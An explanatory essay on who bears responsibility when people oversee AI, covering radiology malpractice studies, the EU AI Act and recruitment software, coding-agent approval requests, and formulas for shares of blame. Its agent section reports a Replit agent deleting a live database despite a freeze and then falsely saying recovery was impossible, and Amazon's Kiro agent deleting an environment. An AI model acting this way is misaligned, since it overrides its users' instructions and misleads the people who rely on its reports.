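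Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 participants. Participants were more likely to hold a radiologist responsible for missing an abnormality if AI had found it. Bernstein said this could leave the radiologist worse off than having no AI. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that participants in the same experiment were less likely to blame a radiologist who had agreed with the AI.

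Telling participants how often the AI was wrong reduced the extra blame, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* A calculation shows why it should. If 200 of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the AI detects 180 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the healthy patients, it raises 490 false alarms, so almost three-quarters of its warnings are wrong. A juror who hears only that "the AI found it" will probably assume the warning is much more reliable.

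Bernstein's team then tested whether the way a radiologist works makes a difference. The preprint of that study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 282 participants read about a hypothetical malpractice case. Nearly 75 per cent thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, compared with 53 per cent if the radiologist had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so the participants were giving credit for extra care.

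All these experiments used written stories, and none had a real jury that heard witnesses and deliberated for days. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether reading a scan twice would also help a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

### When the doctor knows something the AI does not

Grayson Baird, who worked on the radiology experiments with Bernstein, thinks radiologists have several reasons not to disagree with AI. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Radiology Business. Evidence against a radiologist may also be easy to find. *Radiologist burnout*, a journal article on stress in the profession, notes that some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the images.

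The decision model that Agarwal and colleagues use shows how this pressure could work. A radiologist should report a disease when the odds that the patient has it exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss:

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *cost of a false alarm* / *cost of a miss*

If missing a disease is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor reading a scan should report the disease when *p*, the probability that the patient has it, is above 10 per cent. If an AI flags the scan and she worries that the recorded warning would make a miss twice as bad for her, her threshold falls to about 5 per cent.

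Suppose an AI flags a shadow on a man's lung. His doctor sees an old scar in the same place mentioned in his notes, and after considering both, she puts the chance of disease at 7 per cent. She would clear him if nobody could later see the AI's warning, but because others could see it, she orders another scan to protect herself. He gets more radiation and a week of worry, although her medical opinion is the same in either case.

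When the AI finds nothing, a radiologist may instead have less legal reason to keep looking. If she has read that the patient is coughing blood, she has a good reason to look again. But if she finds nothing either, the AI's agreement may protect her in court.

Some pressure to follow the AI might still help on average, because the radiologists in the experiment gave its predictions too little weight. But fear of a lawsuit puts the same pressure on a radiologist who has read the notes as on one who is being stubborn. The juror experiments don't show how people would judge the radiologist who has read the notes. Tobia's and Tacconelli's teams varied only the recommendation and the doctor's decision, so they did not test a doctor who rejected advice because of a fact that the AI lacked. Jurors may well be more forgiving once they hear a specific reason, especially if the doctor wrote it down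 at the time.

### Should hospitals and software companies pay instead?

*Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review, finds that traditional legal doctrines place liability on clinicians. It argues that the law must address how clinicians, developers, manufacturers and healthcare organisations should share liability as AI becomes more autonomous. Radiologists are divided. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and 41 per cent wanted to share it with the manufacturer.

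Hospitals and software companies have much of the control over whether a doctor can catch an AI's mistake. The hospital chooses the program, decides whether radiologists see the patient's history and sets their workload. Monthly scans per radiologist nearly doubled in the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and Tan studied, which could leave less time to question the AI. The company knows which patients it tested the program on and can correct an error for every hospital at once. If the doctor is still held liable for all the harm, she becomes a "liability sink", taking the blame for the hospital's and the company's decisions as well as her own.

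American hospitals are already liable for their employees' negligence, which is why Warren's son could sue Fairview. But many radiologists work for independent groups, so the hospital may be able to deny responsibility for them. A patient may then have to sue the radiologist, the group, the hospital and the software company, and each can blame the others. The EU has made it easier to claim compensation from the software company by extending strict product liability to software.

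There are good reasons to leave some liability with the doctor. She may be the only person who knows that a shadow is an old scar or that a patient cannot tolerate a drug. If she can never be liable for following the AI, she has less reason to mention such facts. Software companies cannot examine patients, and it would be unfair to make them pay because a doctor withheld what she knew.

Companies might also respond to more liability in ways that make their advice worse. They could warn about every faint shadow to avoid being accused of missing one, or refuse to sell software for difficult cases. This resembles the fear, expressed in the Minnesota dissent, that hospitalists would stop answering the telephone. An earlier review of the UK and Ireland, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found courts reluctant to hold developers liable and cited a warning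 that strict rules could impede new technology. But a company that sells advice to thousands of hospitals can insure itself and include the cost in its price, so these concerns are a weak reason to leave all the liability with doctors.

It would probably be best for the hospital to compensate the patient first, even when the radiologist works for an independent group. The hospital could then recover money from the company if the company sold a defective program or concealed its error rate. This would give hospitals a reason to demand error rates before buying and to give radiologists the notes. A doctor who ignored a fact in front of her could still face discipline or a claim from the hospital.

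Doctors would also need some protection when they disagree with AI for a good reason. A hospital could ask the radiologist to write "old scar, unchanged since 2023" beside the AI's warning. If she was wrong, a jury could judge whether she had a sensible reason to clear the patient.

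## The EU AI Act: assigning oversight duties in advance

The European Union's AI Act, a regulation published in July 2024, assigns separate duties to the provider and the deployer of a risky system before anyone uses it, whereas malpractice courts divide liability after a patient is harmed. Most of these duties apply to *high-risk* systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. The duties for such software begin in December 2027.

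Suppose a hospital in Rotterdam has 400 applicants for 30 nursing posts. Software ranks the applicants, and a recruiter invites the top 80 to an interview. Ines, a nurse with 11 years' experience, comes 212th because her application shows a two-year gap. She spent those years nursing in a refugee camp for a charity, but the hospital's online form accepted only employers with a company registration number. The software correctly scored the data it received, much as the reservoir software did.

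### What the provider must disclose and build

Article 13 of the Act requires the provider to supply complete, correct and clear instructions for use. These must state the system's intended purpose, its accuracy in tests, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data and how well the system performs for particular groups. If tests showed that the software undervalues foreign nursing diplomas, the hospital should be able to read that in the instructions.

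*Article 14* covers design. The provider must either build oversight measures into the software or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The software must enable the person overseeing it, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
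- stop it safely

An overseer can have all these abilities and still miss an error, and it is easier to be aware of automation bias than to resist it. The article requires a second person's check only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list, so Ines's ranking does not need a second check. Two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before the deployer acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

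### What the employer must do

Under *Article 26*, the hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the software, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think that using the software as instructed creates a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator.

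The hospital must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the software's purpose. Of the Act's requirements, this one comes closest to addressing Ines's problem. The hospital designed the form, and a form that rejects charity work arguably represents nurses' experience poorly. But the data has to suit the software's purpose, and that does not clearly require each applicant's file to be complete. If the form had included a field for charity work and Ines had left it blank because she thought only paid jobs counted, the hospital would probably have complied.

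| Missing fact | Who must supply or correct it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The software undervalues foreign diplomas | The provider, if it knew or could have foreseen this | 13 |
| The software does not read cover letters | The provider must explain this, and the hospital must train its recruiters accordingly | 13 and 26 |
| The hospital's form leaves out charity work | Probably the hospital | 26 |
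| Ines tells the recruiter about the camp by telephone | Nobody has to act on it, but the recruiter must be able to override the ranking | 14 |
| Only Ines knows the reason for the gap, and nobody asks her | Nobody | None |

All these duties fall on organisations, so the recruiter has no personal duty under these articles to look for a missing fact, or even to use one she has. This gives her some protection from becoming a moral crumple zone, although the hospital could still discipline her.

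A weakness of the Act is that a hospital could appoint a competent, well-trained recruiter with full authority to override the software, and she might still know nothing about Ines beyond the information given to the software. "Necessary support" could include time to phone applicants, but Article 26 does not specify this.

According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, deployers tend to offer an organisation chart as evidence of oversight and assume that it is enough. A chart would not show whether the recruiter had time to read all 400 applications. If she had one eight-hour day, she could spend 72 seconds on each.

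### A provider that leaves the decision to recruiters

Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, examined recruitment software that a municipality was considering. They worked with an auditing firm to trace what information each person and program would have at each step. Brännström co-owns the firm, which was paid for the assessment but not for the research.

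The software interviews applicants by chat, scores each answer and ranks the applicants by their weighted totals. It translates each answer and scores it without reference to the rest of the interview. The researchers thought this limited the scope for discrimination, and the provider's tests found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most used scoring models. But scoring answers separately also removes context, so a nurse who explained a career gap in her second answer could get no credit for the explanation when the software scored her fifth.

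The provider sometimes outsourced the scoring to human assessors, who read the whole interview and so had more opportunity to be biased. Recruiters could not see which scores came from people. They could open an applicant's answers but could not edit the scores or the ranking, so rejecting the ranking took far more work than accepting it. Brännström and colleagues warn that this encourages automation bias. The design may still satisfy Article 14, because recruiters can disregard the ranking.

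The provider said the software was intended to support recruiters, who would make the decisions. Brännström and colleagues argue that this description promotes human oversight but also defers responsibility. If recruiters base their decisions on the provider's scores, the provider is partly responsible for the results. They suggest that providers could accept responsibility for specific parts of the process. For example, a provider might be responsible for scoring each reply accurately, and the employer for how much the scores count. Palantir and Centcom would have benefited from a similar agreement on who checked the age of target records.

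The researchers compared three ways of using the software:

- The municipality uses it only to screen out unsuitable applicants, then discards the scores.
- Recruiters see its scores beside their own, with no rule for combining them.
- It replaces the recruiters' video interviews and produces the shortlist.

In all three cases, the provider could say that recruiters make the decision. But in the third, recruiters would choose from the software's list without learning anything from an interview. An employer that wants real oversight should therefore keep some source of information that does not pass through the software.

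The study took place before the municipality adopted the software, so it does not show that any recruiter accepted a wrong score. Three months later, the municipality told the researchers that it had added formal checkpoints and records to clarify responsibilities.

### When a score counts as the decision

A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by leaving the final decision to a recruiter. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat human involvement as irrelevant to whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The Act exempts some software that only prepares work for a person, but never software that does *profiling*, the automated evaluation of people's characteristics. Software that ranks applicants normally does this.

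EU data-protection law can go further and treat the advice as the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting her score from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company explained its method in general terms but kept the weighting of each factor secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

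Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal of almost every consumer loan application.

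The judges wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender had counted as making a decision, the woman could not have demanded an explanation of the score from SCHUFA. The lender would have had to explain it, but generally did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. The ruling requires the company that has this information to provide the explanation.

The same court strengthened that duty in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data. If the agency claims that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

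Ines's case resembles the SCHUFA case because the recruiter interviewed the top 80 and never opened the other applications, so the ranking probably determined the outcome for her. But SCHUFA ran its scoring for its own purposes, whereas a recruitment software company often processes data on the employer's behalf. In that situation, the hospital would usually be responsible under the GDPR, and could not describe an automatic rejection as a human decision.

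A practical problem with the SCHUFA test is that the adviser may not know how heavily its customers rely on its advice. A lender that refuses every low scorer draws strongly on the score, but the judges set no threshold, and SCHUFA cannot see what else a loan officer has read. A company that sells scores can at least ask its customers how they use the scores. The law could also change, because EU legislators are still negotiating the Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

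The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions use personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which is not legal guidance, similarly recommends that deployers treat a system as automated if its operators rely heavily on its advice. It adds that putting a human into the process does not ensure better results, "nor should it serve as a means to deflect accountability".

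One of its examples is the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used to set grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group with no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm. By the standard of Article 26, the group lacked authority, even if its members were competent.

### Whether overseers catch errors

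Older research gave conflicting answers on whether human oversight works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies give false reassurance, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. Articles 14 and 26 do not require employers to produce such evidence.

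De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova's *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) was more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate, with help from software that scores the risk. A technical fault had made the software display some wrong scores. The screeners were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

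The screeners had also heard or read the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves. This may explain why they did better than Green's critique would suggest, although the study covered one county and one accidental fault.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, by Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports a 2025 experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews afterwards, they indicated that they needed guidance on when to override the advice.

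In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose applicants for 16 occupations, with advice from simulated AI that sometimes favoured one race. Participants tended to follow the AI, choosing the applicants it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. They were not all professional recruiters, and no one's job depended on their choices. But the Joint Research Centre's participants, who were professionals, also failed to correct a biased system.

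Overseers can still be useful when they have information that the AI lacked. In Allegheny County, a screener could compare the score with facts about the family, and additional information also helped in the radiology experiments. Participants in the hiring experiments had only the applicants' details and the AI's advice, and a single recommendation seldom reveals a bias.

Someone who reviews many decisions together can find biases that a recruiter cannot see in one application. Gaube, Langer and colleagues distinguish *real-time* oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, which looks for problems across many of them, in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026). Ines's recruiter would see a nurse with a gap in her record, while an analyst who compared all 400 rankings might notice that almost nobody with charity experience had reached the top 80. The hospital's duty to monitor the software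 could cover systemic oversight, but only as far as the provider's instructions call for it.

Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A hospital could test for this problem by adding 50 invented applications from strong nurses whom the software ranks too low. If recruiters overrode the ranking for only two of them, the hospital would know it could not rely on their approval. The test would supply the evidence Green wanted, at little cost.

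### When the duties begin

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to recruitment software and other systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts.

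The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). But The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on the remaining standards.

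The Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore keep using an old ranking program for years without taking on the duties in Article 26. Systems meant for public authorities, such as the municipality, however, must eventually comply even if nobody changes them.

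The guidelines the Commission published in May are a non-binding draft and cover only which systems are high-risk. Guidance on what providers and deployers must do is still to come, so nobody has yet officially explained how much time or information counts as "necessary support".

### Who would compensate the applicant

A breach of the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act does not entitle the injured person to compensation, which they would have to seek under other laws. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, someone in Ines's position could complain to the regulator and ask the hospital to explain what part the software played in her rejection.

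In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI liability directive to make such claims easier. Under the directive, if a deployer had failed to follow the instructions or had supplied irrelevant data, a court could have presumed that this caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

The proposal would have done little for people harmed by bad advice. Its explanatory text excluded cases in which a person had merely taken the AI's advice into account, on the ground that the harm could then be traced to a human act. The judges in the SCHUFA case took the better approach by considering how much the lender relied on the score.

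The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused her harm, but not that the company was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of Article 14 could therefore help a claimant.

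Under the directive, if defective software and a careless doctor together injure a patient, the doctor's carelessness does not reduce what the software company owes the patient. The company may still be able to recover part of that money from the doctor or the hospital. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, by contrast, the driver's fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed.

How the directive applies to advice that is simply wrong is less clear, because it does not treat information as a product. In 2021, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held under the previous directive that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A software company might argue that its recommendations are like the newspaper's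 advice. That argument seems weak for a diagnostic program, whose function is to give accurate recommendations.

None of this would help Ines. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover lost earnings without such harm, or discrimination on its own. She might claim under the GDPR if the hospital had unlawfully automated its decision, but she would have to prove that she suffered actual damage. If her gap had been maternity leave, she would have a much stronger claim against the hospital, because under EU equality law, less favourable treatment of a woman related to maternity leave is sex discrimination.

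## AI agents: who answers for an action a person approved

Recruitment software ranks applicants and leaves the recruiter to decide whom to reject. An *AI agent* can also carry out the action it recommends, such as editing a file, sending an email or deleting a database. Many agents ask a person for permission first. Whoever approves the request is then the operator, even though the software carries out the action.

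### What an approval request shows

Programming agents ask for permission especially often. The programming agent Claude Code originally asked for approval before changing any file or running any command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user typically sees the command's text and chooses whether to allow it.

Suppose a developer named Priya asks an agent to clear old test data from her company's servers. The agent finds a database called "orders_test" that nobody has opened for two months, and asks for permission to delete it. Priya reads the command, sees nothing wrong and clicks "allow". But the finance department's invoicing program reads that database on the last day of every quarter. Neither Priya nor the agent knew this, and they could not have learned it from the command, but someone in finance could have told them.

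A program can look up some missing facts for itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews commands before they run. The check now receives the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also now looks at whether a destination is public or private before the agent sends code there. Neither addition would reveal that finance needs a database with "test" in its name.

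### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. They are much more critical of larger proposals, and reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent submits for approval.

In an experiment described in the same article, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Uber's safety drivers had a similar problem.

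Many users have stopped reading some requests. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval each time, and many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automated check the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so it had an interest in showing that people are poor reviewers. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. The article also reports that, among real sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users may choose manual approval for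 different kinds of work, and an AI model did the grading.

The experiment measured inattention, because a careful reader could have spotted the planted command. Priya read her command carefully and still made a mistake. The automated check would probably have made the same mistake with only the information she had.

### Replit: an agent that ignored a freeze

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit deleted a company's live database without asking anyone. Jason Lemkin was using Replit's service, which builds software from instructions in ordinary language, to make an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business.

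According to the company's own account on SaaStr, the agent received empty results from the database after nine days of work. It then ran commands that destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. His project's instruction file also required the agent to show him every proposed change and wait for permission, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. But these were only instructions to a language model, and nothing in Replit's system enforced them. The agent had direct access to the live data.

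When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" because the database appeared empty. Language models generate such explanations afterwards, so this is weak evidence of what went wrong. The agent also told him, falsely, that he could not restore the data. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and Lemkin eventually recovered everything he needed without relying on its advice.

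The agent apparently could not tell why its queries had come back empty. SaaStr did not know that the development and live versions of the app shared one database. In its account, SaaStr asks, "Our fault?" and explains that nobody there had imagined such an arrangement. Replit had designed the shared database and could have changed it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not blame Lemkin. According to NDTV, he called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and promised a refund and an investigation. He announced that Replit would separate the databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent works with a development database and the published app uses a separate one.

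The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin, pointing out that Replit's quick-start guide described how to reverse database changes, so he could have checked the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. That is a fair criticism of what he did after the deletion, but it is irrelevant to the deletion itself. He took some risk by putting real records in a tool he had used for little more than a week, but most of the responsibility was Replit's. Services like Replit promise that people without technical training can build working software, and such people can't be expected to ask whether test and live data are separate.

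### Kiro: Amazon blames the user

Amazon responded very differently when one of its own agents was involved in a failure. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business, were using the company's coding agent, Kiro. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro had determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. The resulting outage lasted 13 hours and mainly affected China, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

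Amazon published a reply that attributed the disruption to user error, specifically a "misconfigured role", and not to AI. A role here is a set of permissions that a person or program can use. The company said the disruption affected one service, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. It denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

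Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but in this case it reportedly worked with an engineer who had broader permissions, according to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*. The Decoder reports that AWS did not require a second engineer to review such changes until after the incidents. Amazon's statement doesn't cover who configured the role, whether anyone saw the deletion before it happened, or what information Kiro had about the environment, such as whether customers were using it.

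If the newspaper's account is correct, the role made the deletion possible and the agent carried it out, so both were causes. A person with the same role could have caused the same damage, as Amazon says, but an experienced engineer would be unlikely to delete a live service to repair it. Calling the incident "user error, not AI" ignores the agent's part, and blaming "humans, not AI" for the Minab strike has the same weakness.

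The phrase also draws attention away from Amazon, which made the tool, employed the engineers and decided how many people had to review a change. An AWS employee quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", and called the outages "entirely foreseeable". If that is true, managers should have required the second reviewer earlier, much as Skyguide's managers should have kept two controllers at work.

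Amazon's retail business also had a series of outages, some of them involving AI-assisted changes. It decided to make senior engineers sign off on such changes, according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). A senior engineer is more likely to know what else depends on a database. But if she receives 50 requests a day, she may approve them as automatically as everyone else does, and her signature would then mainly determine whom the company blames.

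### What providers expect of models and customers

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 uses "operator" for a company that builds a product on its model, which here would be Replit rather than Lemkin. It says the model often cannot see the wider situation and should be especially careful before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. OpenAI's Model Spec, which calls such a company a "developer", says the model should weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the disruption of interrupting the user, and favour actions that can be undone.

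Both sets of rules would support asking Priya before deleting the database, but neither could supply the fact about the invoices. They also describe intended behaviour and don't guarantee that an agent will follow it. Lemkin's instructions were more explicit than either document, and the agent still broke them.

Under the two companies' commercial terms, customers are responsible for deciding whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. In its constitution, Anthropic similarly expects operators to take responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves, because its automated check does not eliminate the risk.

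This advice is sensible, but it depends on the user recognising that a change is high-stakes, and Priya thought she was deleting test data. Like Palantir's statement that it was not responsible for data quality, the advice makes someone responsible for checking but doesn't ensure that they are able to check.

### Settling responsibility before the agent acts

Requiring a person to approve every action defeats the purpose of an agent, and reviewing the actions afterwards may be too late. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that people do more of their oversight before the agent starts.

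Their example is a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. The agent declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a late request. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. She would object to that pattern, but she could have approved every refusal without noticing it.

Baum and colleagues call the person who delegates the work the *principal*. Before the agent starts, she writes a "normative agenda" that covers four things:

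- the purposes of the work, and which comes first if they conflict
- what the agent may and may not do
- the values and commitments it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case
- the conditions under which it must return the decision to a person

She later compares the agent's record with the agenda and revises the agenda where it was inadequate. Priya's agenda might require the agent to ask the owner before deleting any database, whatever its name.

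If the agent causes a harm that the principal's role required her to guard against, she is answerable in Kiener's sense, even if she was not at fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person can answer for a harm only if she had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what she did. Baum and colleagues reply that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. Priya could not have foreseen the missing invoices when she clicked "allow", but the month before, she could have written a rule about deletions.

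Who has to answer depends on what failed:

| What happened | Who must answer |
|---|---|
| The agenda was reasonable and the principal inspected the results, but harm occurred anyway | The principal, without blame |
| The principal wrote a careless agenda or neglected to inspect the results | The principal, who may also deserve blame |
| The agenda was reasonable, but the system could not represent it or did not follow it | The provider |

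The principal and the provider can both be fully answerable, as in Kiener's example of the self-driving car. Lemkin's case fits the last row best, because he clearly ordered a freeze and Replit's system did not enforce it. The account does not cover Amazon's case, because it leaves out principals that are institutions or several people who share oversight.

Employers may not respect the distinction between answerability and blame. A manager who hears that Priya "answers for" the deletion may fire her. Baum and colleagues recognise a related danger, that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. They also think organisations should delay using a high-risk agent if it needs this kind of oversight and current systems cannot support it. That is demanding, but delay is better than making someone answer for an agenda that the software can deviate from.

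### Asking the person the right question

In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that "human in the loop" returns a decision to a person without telling her what she is supposed to decide. For example, a rule that sends "complex cases" to a human leaves her to work out what makes them complex. They would instead have a customer-service agent hand over a call when it cannot determine whether the customer wants sympathy or a practical remedy.

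Their method starts with a judgment and the setting in which it applies. Staff record a condition under which the judgment holds and a real case in which it failed, then look for the one variable that explains the difference. When the value of that variable is unknown in a new case, Li and Zhao call it a *suspension* and write it as:

*q<sub>d</sub>*(*x*) = ?

Here *d* is the variable, *x* is the present case and *q* is the question that would establish the value.

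Priya's company judges that staff can delete a test database. That is right when nobody has opened the database for two months and nothing else needs it, but it was wrong when the invoicing program needed one at the end of the quarter. The next request could therefore include this note for Priya: "Unknown: whether any other program uses this database. Please confirm with its owner."

The method works best after somebody has made the mistake, so it might not have saved the first set of invoices. It also needs honest reports, and Li and Zhao warn that employees may become less candid if a permanent record connects failures to their names.

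### When approval accepts responsibility

Priya's first approval should add little to her responsibility. She approved the command she had read, and she owes the finance department an explanation. But she is not to blame for the lost database unless she had reason to suspect that someone needed it, for example because company rules required her to call finance before any deletion.

Her position changes if the request names the unknown fact. If she confirms, without checking, that no other program uses the database, she has vouched for something she did not know, and it is fair to blame her if she had the time and means to check. But if only finance can see which programs use the database, and nobody there answers her, the company cannot make her responsible for the risk by requiring her to click a button. The EU AI Act reflects a similar idea by requiring deployers to support the people who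 oversee their AI systems.

An approval should also count for much less if it rests on a false statement. If the agent reports that it has checked for other programs when it has not, the provider should not be able to rely on Priya's approval, just as a surgeon who conceals a serious risk cannot rely on the patient's signature. Priya would have a weaker excuse if she knew that the agent often reported checks it had not made.

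Standing permissions are harder to judge because the user never sees the particular action. One Claude Code option that skips all the checks has "dangerously" in its name, so a developer who chooses it has accepted a general risk, though her employer may not have. Someone who leaves the automated check on because it is the default has accepted much less risk. The provider chose that default and designed the check that let the command through.

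Priya's company could also have kept deleted databases for 30 days before erasing them. Finance would then have recovered its orders, even though neither Priya nor the agent knew about the invoices.

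## Calculating shares of responsibility

The Miami jury that put Tesla's share of the fault at 33 per cent did not have to show how it reached that figure. Researchers have proposed formulas for calculating such shares. One measures how close a person came to deciding a particular outcome, and another measures how much a person usually adds to a machine's advice. Someone who approves a machine's advice can score 1 on one formula and almost 0 on the other.

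### Counting the changes that would have mattered

People ordinarily say that an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when a candidate wins an election 11–0, because no single vote made the difference. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, count a vote as a cause if it would have been decisive after some other votes had changed. They then define an agent's degree of responsibility as:

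*responsibility* = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent. In a 6–5 election, *k* is 0 for each of the winner's voters, so each has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch before one more switch would change the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Someone who did not cause the outcome has a responsibility of 0.

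Suppose a bakery uses software to write allergen labels. A supplier adds sesame to a seed mix, nobody enters the change in the recipe file, and the software leaves sesame off the label. Marta, who reviews the labels, approves it, and a customer with an allergy is hospitalized. Either a correct label or a refusal from Marta would have prevented the harm on its own, so the wrong label and her approval each have a responsibility of 1.

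Now add a second reviewer, Tom, who also approves the label. The result depends on the bakery's rule.

| Rule for releasing a label | Marta | Tom | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta reviews alone | 1 | – | 1 |
| Either reviewer's approval is enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both must approve | 1 | 1 | 1 |

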